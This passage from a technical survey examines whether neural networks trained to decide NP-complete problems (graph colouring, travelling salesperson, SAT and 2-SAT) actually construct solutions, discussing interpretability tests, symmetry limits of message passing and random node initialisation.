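However, networks trained on conflicts are still not competitive with the best classical methods on hard random graphs. Skenderi and colleagues tested an improved version of the network from 2022. On graphs with up to 256 vertices, it coloured 92% of those known to be three-colourable and 69% of those known to be five-colourable. They estimate that, on very large graphs, it stops finding five-colourings once the average number of neighbours per vertex reaches a threshold no higher than 11.4. Focused Metropolis Search, the classical method that also did best on their logical formulas, keeps finding them up to about 13.0, close to the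 limit of 13.7 at which they cease to exist. On five-colour graphs with 1,024 vertices, the network took 108 seconds on average, compared with 0.02 seconds for the classical method.

Vanderbush and Weber (2026) report a more favourable result in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Approximate k-Coloring with Recursive Warm Starts*. Local search did best on small graphs, but their network did better on large ones. They aimed for few conflicts rather than none and compared the network with a lightweight greedy search, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

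In *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring*, Le, Zhao and Weber (2026) keep the clustering readout but change the training. They train a network on graphs with known colourings, using a loss that rewards vertices of the same colour for having embeddings along the same line and adjacent vertices for having perpendicular ones. They proved that, if the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are colours, the loss reaches its minimum exactly when both conditions hold everywhere. Clustering would then recover the colouring.

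In experiments, the network produced colourings with few conflicts and matched or sometimes beat greedy methods. So embeddings from a graph neural network can support this readout well when the network is trained for it. Training on yes/no labels only requires a correct answer, and the colouring network reached 82% accuracy without arranging its embeddings this way.

### Deciding whether a short tour exists

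In the travelling salesperson problem, a tour visits every city once and returns to the start. The decision version is to decide whether there is a tour no longer than a given target. Such a tour is a witness, because anyone can add up its distances and compare the total with the target.

In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on this question. It keeps an embedding for each city and each edge between cities. Each edge's initial embedding is computed from its length and the target cost, while all cities start with the same learned embedding. Edges and cities exchange messages for 32 iterations, and the network then combines votes from the edges into a yes-or-no answer.

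The training maps had 20 to 40 random points in a square. A solver found the length of the shortest tour for each map. The researchers asked the network twice whether the map had a tour within a target length, once with a target 2% above the shortest length (yes) and once with a target 2% below it (no). The network reached 80% accuracy on 2,048 new questions.

A network could judge whether a tour within the target length exists without constructing one, by estimating the length of the shortest tour and comparing it with the target. Prates and colleagues note that for many random points in a square, the shortest tour's length is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of points. The network could start from this relationship and refine its estimate using the distances between the points.

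Their accuracy figures fit this explanation closely. Suppose the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. When the target is d% above or below the best cost, the expected accuracy is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. An accuracy of 80% at d = 2 implies that σ is about 2.4%, which predicts the accuracy at other values of d. The same calculation works, with σ at about 5.6%, for a second set of maps with random distances, adjusted so that no detour is shorter than the direct route.

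| Target above or below the best cost by | Random points: measured | Predicted | Random distances: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 66% | 57% | 57% |
| 2% | 80% | (fitted) | 64% | (fitted) |
| 5% | 98% | 98% | 82% | 81% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The fit doesn't prove that the network estimates tour lengths, since a network that built approximate tours could also be wrong by varying amounts. But a real tour can never be shorter than the best one, so a network that relied on real tours would err only by wrongly answering no. This network tended to answer yes when the target equalled the best length. When the researchers searched for the target at which its answer changed, they obtained lengths up to 27% below the true optimum for eight of nine benchmark maps. The network also did no better than guessing on maps with completely random distances, where the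 geometric regularities don't apply.

In another interpretation, Prates and colleagues conjecture that the network starts from the answer that a tour exists and then searches for a disproof, the reverse of NeuroSAT's behaviour. They infer this from the final answers for different targets, not from votes during a run, and a slightly low cost estimate would produce the same pattern.

They didn't extract any tours. They hoped that different training data might produce a network that answers no by default, as NeuroSAT does, and that a tour might then be readable from its edge embeddings. A readout could look for a cluster of edges that forms a single loop through all the cities. With 40 cities, it would have to pick 40 edges out of 780. Finding many of the right edges would mean little unless the readout did better than one that used only edge lengths, because good tours mostly use short edges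 and the network receives every edge's length as input.

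## A small transformer that decides 2-SAT by testing assignments

A network can also reach a correct yes by testing every possible assignment at once, without settling on any of them. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) describe a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that does roughly this. They trained it to label formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They also set out formal tests for whether a description of a network is accurate, and applied them to their own description of this one.

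### Ten clauses over five variables

In 2-SAT, every clause has two literals. The formulas here have ten clauses over five variables, and the trained transformer classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

2-SAT is much easier than general SAT. The clause (x1 or x2) amounts to two implications: if x1 is false then x2 is true, and if x2 is false then x1 is true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, a chain of such implications leads from the variable to its negation and another leads back. A program can check for this quickly, even with millions of variables, without trying any assignments.

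With five variables, however, testing every assignment also takes little computation, because there are only 2^5 = 32. The transformer learned something closer to this method. In the 2025 conference version of *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues summarise what it learned as a simple parser followed by "an approximate brute-force evaluation".

### From clauses to an answer

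A transformer keeps an embedding for each position in its input and uses attention to move information between positions. In this network, the first layer gathers each clause at the position of its second literal. A transformer that reads from left to right can't do this at an earlier position, because the second literal is the first position with access to both literals. After the first layer, ten positions each hold a whole clause.

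The second layer combines the clauses and passes the result to its neurons, units that each output one number. Palumbo and colleagues trace the answer to 34 of them. Each becomes active when one of a few particular assignments satisfies the formula. The network answers yes if at least one of the 34 is active and no otherwise.

A single neuron can test an assignment. A two-literal clause is false under the 8 of 32 assignments that make both its literals false. Suppose a neuron's input starts at 1, each clause that is false under the assignment FTFTF (x1 false, x2 true, x3 false, x4 true, x5 false) subtracts 1 or more, and the other clauses change nothing. If the neuron outputs zero whenever its input is zero or less, it fires exactly when FTFTF satisfies the formula. The transformer's actual neurons only approximate this, and many cover more than one assignment.

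### What a firing neuron reveals

Consider this formula:

(not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2) and (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or not x3) and (x3 or x4) and (not x4 or not x5) and (x2 or x5) and (not x3 or x4) and (x4 or not x5) and (not x1 or not x3)

The first two clauses force x1 to be false, the third then forces x2 to be true, and the next three fix x3, x4 and x5, so only FTFTF satisfies the formula. Neuron 150 is one of the neurons that Palumbo and colleagues associate with this assignment.

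Suppose that a neuron covers three assignments, FTFTF, FTFTT and TTFTF, and that it fires for this formula. (The list is made up.) We then have three candidates instead of 32, and checking them against the clauses leaves one:

| Candidate | First clause it makes false | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| FTFTF | none | Yes |
| FTFTT | (not x4 or not x5) | No |
| TTFTF | (not x1 or not x2) | No |

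We can also use neurons that don't activate. If another neuron covers only TTFTF and doesn't activate, that candidate is probably wrong, and we can drop it without looking at the formula.

This readout is less impressive than NeuroSAT's because there are only 32 assignments, so it could find a solution without the network by checking each one against the formula. A fair test at this size would require the readout to identify a satisfying assignment from the neurons alone, and would compare the result with guessing.

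Palumbo and colleagues publish the assignments for each neuron but don't measure how often the firing neurons lead to a satisfying assignment. They give two versions of the lists, one that covers all 32 assignments and one that leaves out TFTFF and TTTFT. If the second version is right, no neuron would fire for a formula whose only satisfying assignment is one of those two, and the network would wrongly answer no.

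### Tests for an account of a network

An account like this one is hard to verify, since a plausible story about a few neurons may leave out much of what the network does. Palumbo and colleagues therefore propose axioms that an account must approximately satisfy. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs by following simplified values instead of exact ones. For example, you can tell from the signs alone that (−3) × 5 is negative. The simplification is sound if the sign of the exact result always matches the sign calculated this way.

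The same comparison works for a network. It needs two translations:

- **Abstraction**, α, turns activations into terms of the account, such as a list of clauses, or "on" and "off" for each of the 34 neurons.
- **Concretisation**, γ, turns those terms back into activations that the network can use.

Let a be the activations after the first layer, and let t be the network's own computation from there to the 34 neurons. Let h be the account's version, which takes a list of clauses and uses the assignment lists to predict which neurons are on. One kind of axiom requires the account to predict the network's internal state:

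α(t(a)) = h(α(a))

The other kind requires that the account can replace that part of the network without changing the answer. If r is the rest of the network, from the neurons to the output, then

r(γ(h(α(a)))) = r(t(a))

An account can still be valid if it fails on a small share of inputs, so each test produces an error rate. Palumbo and colleagues apply each kind of test both to single parts and to everything from the input up to a given point, because small errors can add up from one part to the next.

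These tests are closely related to causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. The earlier warning by Sutter and colleagues about overly complex maps also applies here. Reducing a neuron to "on" or "off" is about as simple as a map can be, which makes a good fit at the neurons more meaningful.

### How well the account fits

The results depend heavily on which test one looks at:

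| Test | Formulas on which it fails |
|---|---|
| Replace the first layer with the account: does the answer change? | about 4% |
| Replace the 34 neurons with the account: does the answer change? | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| Predict the states of the 34 neurons: is any of them wrong? | 18% to 31% |

The 4% for the first layer is small but not negligible, since the network itself is wrong on only 0.24% of formulas. The account describes the first layer as computing only a list of clauses. Either the layer also passes on something else that the second layer uses, or the activations that stand in for a clause differ slightly from those the second layer normally receives.

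The last two rows show that the account often mispredicts at least one neuron for a given formula, but replacing the neurons with its predictions almost never changes the answer. This is partly because the last row counts a formula as a failure if even one of 34 predictions is wrong. The average error rate per neuron could be as low as 0.5% to 0.9% (18%/34 to 31%/34), though it would be higher if the errors tend to occur together.

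Even so, an error rate of around 1% is less impressive than it sounds, because the neurons are usually off. A given assignment satisfies a random two-literal clause with probability 3/4, and ten of them with probability

(3/4)^10 ≈ 5.6%

A neuron that tests one assignment would therefore be on for about 6% of random formulas, so always predicting "off" would be wrong only about 6% of the time. The account predicts the neurons' activity much better than that, but it clearly misses some of what makes them fire.

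The "or" explains the rest, because one firing neuron is enough for a yes. If the account misses one firing neuron but correctly predicts another, it still predicts yes. More than one neuron can fire for the same formula, since a random formula has 32 × 5.6% ≈ 1.8 satisfying assignments on average and several neurons may cover the same assignment.

For the same reason, the low replacement figures are weak evidence that the individual neurons behave as the account describes. Suppose the lists together cover all 32 assignments. Under the account, at least one neuron is then on exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the predicted states are enough to decide every formula correctly. If any neuron that is on produces a yes, the answer after the replacement will always be correct, and it will differ from the original network's answer only on the 0.24% of formulas that the network gets wrong.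 The best measured figure, 0.3%, is close to that. But shuffling the lists among the 34 neurons would give the same result, even though the account would then be wrong about nearly every neuron. Only the test of neuron states would reveal the mistake, so its figure of 18% to 31% is more informative.

### Why one neuron can't cover two assignments exactly

Some of these errors may be unavoidable for any account that describes a neuron by a list of assignments. Take a neuron that is supposed to fire when either FTFTF or FTFTT satisfies the formula. Start with eight clauses that both assignments satisfy, and add two more in four different ways:

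| Two added clauses | FTFTF satisfies them? | FTFTT satisfies them? | The neuron should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 or x5), (x3 or x5) | No | Yes | on |
| (x1 or not x5), (x3 or not x5) | Yes | No | on |
| (x1 or x5), (x1 or not x5) | No | No | off |
| (x3 or x5), (x3 or not x5) | No | No | off |

The first two rows together contain the same four clauses as the last two. If each clause adds a fixed amount to the neuron's input, the inputs in the first two rows must have the same sum as those in the last two. But to get all four cases right, the first two inputs would have to be above the neuron's threshold and the last two at or below it, which would make the first sum larger. So the neuron will get at least one of the four cases wrong.

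This limit doesn't hold exactly for the real network, because attention can weight a clause differently depending on the rest of the formula. But a neuron that mostly adds up evidence from separate clauses can only approximate such a rule, which is one reason to expect the lists to fit imperfectly. The network can still be accurate as long as the neurons' errors rarely coincide and change the answer.

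### Amplified activations

The account predicts only whether a neuron is on or off, so to replace the neurons, Palumbo and colleagues had to choose how active an "on" neuron should be. The replacement worked only with activations larger than the neurons' usual ones.

The output layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and compares it with a threshold. The sum acts as an exact "or" only if each neuron can exceed the threshold alone. As a made-up example, suppose the network answers yes when the sum is above 1, and a formula normally produces activations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three neurons. The sum is 1.2, so the answer is yes. If only two of the three count as "on" under the account, and each is set to a typical 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and the answer changes to no. If "on" is set to 2 instead, one neuron is enough to produce a yes.

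The need for amplification therefore suggests that the network's answer depends on how strongly neurons fire, not just on whether any of them fires, and that weak activity in several neurons can add up to a yes. The account leaves this out, and amplifying the activations compensates for the omission. The 0.3% to 1.3% figures describe how well the account works after this correction, so they don't show that the network normally answers yes because of a single neuron.

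Barez and colleagues distinguish sufficient components, which produce a behaviour when activated alone, from necessary components, without which the behaviour disappears. A yes after amplification shows that strong activity in these neurons is sufficient. To test necessity, one could take a formula with a single satisfying assignment, silence only the neurons that cover that assignment, and see whether the answer changes to no.

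Activations outside their usual range are a common problem in interpretability. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even combining two ordinary activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. The paper also shows that three widely used intervention methods all moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

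They call such a change harmless if it does not affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that has no effect in ordinary runs. In the pernicious case, an intervention can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. On a task in which the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far an intervention's activations were from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

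In a better test, Liu and Chen forced the later neurons to stay within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual. In the unmodified versions of three of the four models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task.

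Hidden pathways are less of a concern for the 34 neurons in the 2-SAT transformer, because very little computation comes after them. The amplified activations mainly add more to the sum that determines the answer. They are meant to change that sum, so they aren't harmless in Grant and colleagues' sense either. A simple check would be to cap each "on" neuron at the highest activation it reaches in ordinary runs and see how many more answers change. Hidden pathways are more of a concern for the first-layer replacement, because the whole second layer processes the activations the account supplies.

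### Testing all candidates or building one

NeuroSAT and the 2-SAT transformer both answer yes when they find evidence of a satisfying assignment. NeuroSAT revises a single candidate, much like a local search, while the transformer tests all the candidates in a single pass.

The difference is clearest when a formula has more than one solution. In the ten-clause example, replacing (not x4 or not x5) with (x4 or x5) makes x5 free, so FTFTF and FTFTT both satisfy the formula. NeuroSAT would have to choose between them to produce a readable assignment. The transformer tests both but doesn't have to select one, because neurons for both assignments can fire together and the output layer only has to detect that at least one fired.

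This approach doesn't scale. The number of assignments doubles with every added variable:

| Variables | Assignments to test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

Even if each neuron covered ten assignments, a network for 40 variables would need over 100 billion neurons. NeuroSAT avoids this because its number of embeddings grows with the size of the formula rather than the number of possible assignments, but it can miss solutions that an exact test of every assignment would find.

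A transformer can also decide formulas over many steps instead of testing everything at once. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes one that does this for formulas with three literals per clause. Because it can take more steps on harder formulas, it doesn't need a separate neuron for every few assignments. The researchers constructed its weights by hand instead of training it, so it proves what a transformer can do but doesn't show what one would learn from yes/no labels. They tested it on pairs of formulas that differ in one literal, much like NeuroSAT's training pairs.

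## When a correct yes requires a solution and when it does not

When NeuroSAT correctly answers yes, its embeddings usually contain a satisfying assignment. The colouring network's embeddings almost never contain a valid colouring, and apparently nobody has extracted a tour from the travelling salesperson network. All three were trained on yes/no labels, so training rewards any method that predicts the labels well. A network is therefore likely to construct solutions only if its embeddings can represent them and it has no easier way to get the answer right.

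### Where the 40 values come from

An assignment to 40 variables takes 40 bits to write down, while a yes/no label carries at most one. NeuroSAT gets the assignment from the formula, not from the label. If a formula has only one satisfying assignment, the formula itself fixes all 40 values, and anyone with enough time could compute them without a label. If it has several, the formula fixes which assignments are allowed, and the network produces one of them.

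During training, the labels help select a general procedure, which the network then uses to compute an assignment for a test formula from the formula alone. A million labels supply at most a million bits, and these go into weights that the network uses for every formula. One bit per formula can be enough to select a procedure that finds assignments, provided that such a procedure predicts the labels better than the alternatives that training can reach.

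### Finding a solution with yes/no questions

As the first section mentioned, anyone with a perfect decider for SAT can find an assignment by fixing one variable at a time. This method, the search-to-decision reduction, keeps each value if the decider answers yes and switches it if the answer is no. Take the satisfiable formula from earlier sections:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (x1 or not x2) and (x2 or not x3) and (not x3 or not x1)

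The decider first confirms that the formula is satisfiable. Then we try false for each variable in turn:

| Values fixed in the question | Answer | What we keep |
|---|---|---|
| x1 false | No | x1 true |
| x1 true, x2 false | Yes | x2 false |
| x1 true, x2 false, x3 false | Yes | x3 false |

The first answer is no because setting x1 to false forces x2 to be false, through (x1 or not x2). Then (x1 or x2 or x3) forces x3 to be true, which violates (x2 or not x3). We don't need to ask whether x1 can be true, since the formula is satisfiable and x1 can't be false.

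The reduction uses one question per variable, so a fast and perfect decider would also give a fast solver. But the person asking the questions builds the solution from the answers, so the decider never needs to hold a whole assignment.

The method also breaks down quickly when the decider makes mistakes. If NeuroSAT answered 40 questions with its 85% accuracy and its errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be

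0.85^40 ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15%. To match the 70% success rate of NeuroSAT's clustering readout, a decider would have to be right about 99.1% of the time on each question.

The independence assumption is crude. Formulas become smaller as we fix variables, and a mistaken no does no harm if the variable's other value also works, but fixing variables also produces formulas unlike those NeuroSAT trained on. Whatever the exact success rate, the clustering readout avoids the problem because it gets all 40 values from a single run. It also shows whether the network had an assignment when it answered yes, which the reduction can't.

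### Correct answers that come without a solution

Even for SAT, there is a method that answers yes correctly without constructing an assignment. It eliminates variables by resolution, the rule behind the proofs of unsatisfiability described earlier. To eliminate x3 from the example, combine every clause that contains x3 with every clause that contains not x3, then discard the originals. Apart from clauses that are always true, this leaves

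(x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2)

Eliminating x2 leaves only x1. No clause contains not x1, so eliminating x1 leaves no clauses. The method never produced the empty clause, so the formula is satisfiable, but the method did not choose values for the variables at any point. We could recover an assignment by going back through the discarded clauses, but that takes further reasoning, which a weak readout such as clustering can't do. The method is also impractical for many large formulas because the number of clauses can grow exponentially.

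In other problems, the proof that a solution exists can be of little help in finding one. If n is an odd prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91, note that 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, so 2^12 leaves a remainder of 1. Since

2^90 = (2^12)^7 × 2^6

the remainder of 2^90 is 2^6 = 64. So 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal that it equals 7 × 13. This simple test misses some composite numbers, such as 341, but there are fast tests that don't. They work on numbers with hundreds of digits, for which finding the factors is so much harder that widely used encryption depends on the difficulty. A network could in principle learn to recognise composite numbers perfectly without representing a single factor, and a probe for factors would find nothing.

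If a decider could answer a different yes/no question, whether n has a factor between 2 and k, we could use it to find a factor by varying k. For 91, the answer is no at k = 6 and yes at k = 7, so 7 is a factor.

A correct yes requires no computation when the answer is always yes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. A network asked whether such a game has an equilibrium would therefore be right if it always answered yes. Because the labels never vary, training on them could not favour a network that finds equilibria. Finding an equilibrium can still be hard, and no known method is fast for every such game, even with two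 players.

### Predicting satisfiability from summary statistics

Another way to answer yes without a solution, on random formulas, is to rely on statistics that correlate with satisfiability. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, tested this on random formulas with three literals per clause. They chose the ratio of clauses to variables at which half the formulas are satisfiable, so counting clauses did not help. The formulas had 100 to 600 variables, and a strong solver typically needed about ten hours for the largest.

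The researchers described each formula by 61 summary features, leaving out any that could solve the formula outright. They then trained a decision forest, in which 99 decision trees vote on the answer. Its accuracy was between 68% and 76%, depending on formula size, and didn't decline as the formulas grew.

Two features did most of the work. One measures how far each variable is from appearing equally often plain and negated. If variable i appears P_i times plain and N_i times negated, and there are n variables, the feature is

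(2/n) × the sum over all variables of |0.5 − P_i / (P_i + N_i)|

In the satisfiable example above, x1 and x2 are balanced, while x3 appears once plain and three times negated, so the feature is (2/3) × 0.25 ≈ 0.17. In the example's unsatisfiable partner, which has (x3 or not x1) as its last clause, every variable is balanced and the feature is 0. Imbalance favours satisfiability, presumably because setting each variable to its more common sign then makes more literals true. NeuroSAT has access to similar information after one iteration, when its first candidate assignment is a majority vote.

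The other feature comes from a linear relaxation of the formula, which lets variables take fractional values between 0 and 1. This feature measures how much the variables' distances from the nearest whole number vary. Xu and colleagues used the two features to build a single decision tree with three leaves, which they trained only on 100-variable formulas. Its accuracy was above 65% at every size tested. They conjecture that it will do better than guessing no matter how large the formulas are.

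On 600-variable formulas, the forest made both kinds of mistake about equally often, wrongly answering yes for 12.9% of them and no for 13.9%. On 40-variable formulas, NeuroSAT wrongly answered yes for 2% and no for 13.5%. A method that answers yes only after finding a solution should err almost entirely by missing solutions, so NeuroSAT's errors look more like those of a search than the forest's do. This is only suggestive, because a statistical predictor can also make few false yes answers if it requires stronger evidence for a yes.

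### The same architecture on ordinary random formulas

In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave two neural networks the formulas themselves instead of summary features. One used NeuroSAT's architecture and ran for 32 iterations. The other, an "exchangeable" network, had eight layers that repeatedly averaged information over the clauses and variables. The table shows the accuracy of both networks when trained only on yes/no labels, and of a decision forest trained on the same kind of features as before.

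| Variables | Forest on summary features | Exchangeable network | NeuroSAT's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| 300 | 74.4% | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| 600 | 81.3% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Average over 11 sizes | 73.5% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

Cameron and colleagues didn't report trying to extract assignments from the networks trained this way, so the main evidence of how the networks reached their answers is their accuracy. NeuroSAT's architecture was 81.6% accurate on 600-variable formulas. If it answered yes only when it had found an assignment, it must have found one for at least 63% of the satisfiable formulas. That seems unlikely in 32 iterations, because the original NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in 26 iterations, although those formulas came from a different generator.

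Search also gets harder as formulas grow, but the networks' accuracy did not fall. A version of the exchangeable network that also learned from assignments reached 81% on 600-variable formulas after training only on 100-variable ones. We would expect this if the networks were estimating a statistic that becomes more stable in larger formulas, and Cameron and colleagues conjecture something similar. The forest reached the same accuracy at 600 variables using only summary features.

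Networks with NeuroSAT's architecture may therefore have learned to search for solutions when trained on one set of formulas and to estimate satisfiability when trained on another. Researchers could test this directly by applying the clustering readout to the networks trained on ordinary random formulas. If those networks search, the readout should recover satisfying assignments for most of the satisfiable formulas they answer correctly.

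### What pairs remove

The pairs in NeuroSAT's training data make this kind of estimate much less useful. Giving both formulas in a pair the same answer gets exactly one right, so a network can do better than 50% only if negating a single literal sometimes changes its answer. If the test set consists of complete pairs, NeuroSAT got both formulas right in at least 69% of them, since its accuracy was 73% on satisfiable formulas and 96% on unsatisfiable ones.

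To see why a summary feature fails here, consider the balance of signs again. In a formula with 40 variables that each appear about 20 times, negating one literal changes the feature by

(2/40) × (1/20) = 0.0025

With random signs, the feature's standard deviation across formulas is about 0.021, more than eight times the difference within a pair. Even if the satisfiable member of every pair had the higher value, the best threshold would classify only about 52% of formulas correctly. The difference in the three-variable example is large because the example is small.

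This calculation doesn't cover every possible statistic. For example, negating a single literal can shift the whole solution of a linear relaxation, so features based on the relaxation might change more.

### Two formulas that NeuroSAT can't tell apart

A network can also fail to represent a solution because of symmetry. Suppose six vertices are joined in a ring and neighbours must have different truth values. This formula is satisfiable because the values can alternate around the ring. If the same six vertices form two separate triangles instead, the formula is unsatisfiable, since with only two possible values, two neighbours in each triangle must share one.

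As a formula, each edge between vertices u and v becomes two clauses:

(u or v) and (not u or not v)

The ring and the triangles both have six edges, so both formulas have 12 literals and 12 clauses. Each clause has two literals, and each literal appears in two clauses because each vertex has two neighbours.

NeuroSAT starts with the same embedding for every literal, ℓ, and the same embedding for every clause, c. In both formulas, an iteration is then

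c ← C_update(c, 2 · L_msg(ℓ))

ℓ ← L_update(ℓ, 2 · C_msg(c), ℓ)

The last ℓ is the embedding of the literal's negation, which is the same as the literal's own. These updates don't depend on whether the vertices form a ring or triangles. After any number of iterations, all the literals still share one embedding, and it is the same in both formulas. The votes and the answer are therefore the same too, so NeuroSAT must be wrong about one of the two formulas, whatever its weights.

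If the network answers yes to both, its yes for the ring is correct, but its embeddings can't contain an assignment, as with the symmetric three-variable formula in the first section.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, turn the same two graphs into integer programs, with the equation x_i + x_j = 1 for each edge. On the ring, the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 solve the equations. On a triangle, the three equations add up to 2(x1 + x2 + x3) = 3, which is impossible for whole numbers. Setting every variable to one half solves the equations on both graphs, so only the whole-number requirement makes one program solvable and the other not.

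### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

The general form of this limit comes from the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart. The test first gives all nodes of the same kind the same tag. In each round, it gives every node a new tag that records the node's old tag and the tags of its neighbours. It stops when a round no longer separates any nodes that shared a tag, and it counts two graphs as different if some tag appears more often in one than in the other.

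Message passing works much like the test, with embeddings instead of tags. If all nodes of one kind start with the same embedding, a graph neural network like NeuroSAT can't separate nodes or graphs that the test doesn't separate, though in principle a network can separate any that it does. Chen and colleagues proved that for any finite set of integer programs in which the test gives every node its own tag, some network correctly determines which programs have solutions, and another can approximate an optimal solution for each solvable program with bounded variables. The theorem doesn't establish how large such networks must be or whether training would find them.

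Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that symmetry can affect an entire class of hard formulas. In 3-regular SAT, which is NP-complete, every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. The test can't distinguish between any two such formulas with the same number of variables, so a network like NeuroSAT must give both the same answer.

Stronger versions of the test tag groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and researchers have built networks that imitate them. These networks can distinguish the ring from the triangles, but their memory use grows steeply with k. Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that no fixed k is enough for every formula. For each k, they constructed a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one, with a number of variables proportional to k, that the test on groups of k nodes can't distinguish.

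Their formulas encode the problem of directing every edge of a graph so that each vertex has an even number of outgoing edges. Each edge is outgoing at exactly one end, so the counts add up to the number of edges, and they can all be even only if that number is even. In a connected graph, this condition is also sufficient. The second formula "twists" one edge so that it counts as outgoing at both ends or at neither, which changes the total by one and reverses the answer. On a well-connected graph, each small part of the twisted formula looks the same as in the original, so the contradiction appears only in the formula as a whole.

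The limit also affects the search-to-decision reduction. Fixing a variable marks its literals and can break a symmetry. One fixed variable is enough to separate the ring from the triangles. But Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that if the version for groups of k nodes can't separate two formulas, fixing up to about k/2 variables may not help. For any such choice of values in the first formula, some matching choice in the second leaves the two indistinguishable to an ordinary graph neural network. In their hardest examples, this holds even after fixing a constant fraction of the variables.

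None of this follows from SAT being hard. Planar SAT is also NP-complete, yet the version of the test for groups of four nodes tells all planar formulas (those whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges) apart. Even once formulas have been told apart, working out which ones are satisfiable can take a great deal of computation.

### How often symmetry matters

Peltonen and Wattenhofer measured the limit in practice by taking satisfiable formulas and forcing all literals with the same tag to have the same value. If no satisfying assignment remained, no network limited by the ordinary test could output one.

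Random formulas almost always passed. Formulas from NeuroSAT's generator nearly always needed no more than two rounds of tagging, and random formulas with three literals per clause usually needed three. Symmetry is therefore not a plausible reason for NeuroSAT's failures on its own test set.

Of 448 satisfiable formulas from the annual SAT competitions of 2020 to 2025, only 234 passed. The failures included all ten formulas from a family that encodes a grid-colouring problem, whose regular structure leaves many literals with the same tag. For the 214 formulas that failed, a network like NeuroSAT could still answer yes correctly, but its literal embeddings could not contain a satisfying assignment. Passing doesn't mean that a network could solve the formula, so 234 is an upper limit on how many of these formulas such a network could solve. The sample excludes files over 10 megabytes.

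### What random starting embeddings change

Giving each node a random starting embedding removes the symmetry. On a triangle, a message that travels three steps can return to the vertex it came from, where the network can detect the vertex's own random numbers. On the six-vertex ring, a message needs six steps to go around. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same two graphs to explain why random starting embeddings help.

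Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, proved that networks with random starting embeddings can approximate any function of graphs up to a given size, with probability as close to 1 as desired. They tested such networks on 600 pairs of formulas, each with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable member that the ordinary test can't separate. A network with fixed starting embeddings can't exceed 50% accuracy on these pairs, but networks with random ones reached about 97% to 98%.

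However, the networks with random starts learned more slowly, needing over 100 passes through the training data, compared with about ten for a much larger network that works with groups of three nodes. When Abboud and colleagues mixed in formulas that an ordinary network can tell apart, a network with fully random starts got fewer than 60% of those formulas right. Randomising only part of each embedding worked much better, because the rest could still show whether a node was a literal or a clause.

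Abboud and colleagues measured only the yes/no answers, so their results show how well the networks tell formulas apart, but not whether they find assignments. In each pair, small built-in groups of clauses alone determine whether the formula is satisfiable. A network could learn to recognise these groups, much as NeuroUNSAT learned to recognise three contradictions.

Random starting embeddings can help a network construct a solution even when it can already decide correctly without them. The ring has two satisfying assignments, and each is the other with all values reversed. A network that treats a variable and its negation alike gives both the same embedding, however powerful it is. It could still answer yes correctly, and perhaps record which pairs of vertices must have equal values, but it needs some way to distinguish the two assignments, such as random starting embeddings, before it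 can settle on one. Random starts also explain why a version of NeuroSAT that used them often found different solutions to the same formula. Chen and Yang's construction of a network that simulates WalkSAT also starts from random embeddings, so it doesn't apply directly to the original NeuroSAT.

### Why the cases differ

NeuroSAT's training data made simple statistics nearly useless for predicting the answer. Its random formulas also had little symmetry, so the literals could develop different embeddings. The colouring network also trained on closely matched pairs, but message passing makes it hard for similar neighbours to get the different embeddings that a colouring requires. The travelling salesperson network could answer by estimating the length of the shortest tour, and the 2-SAT transformer could test all 32 assignments without choosing one.

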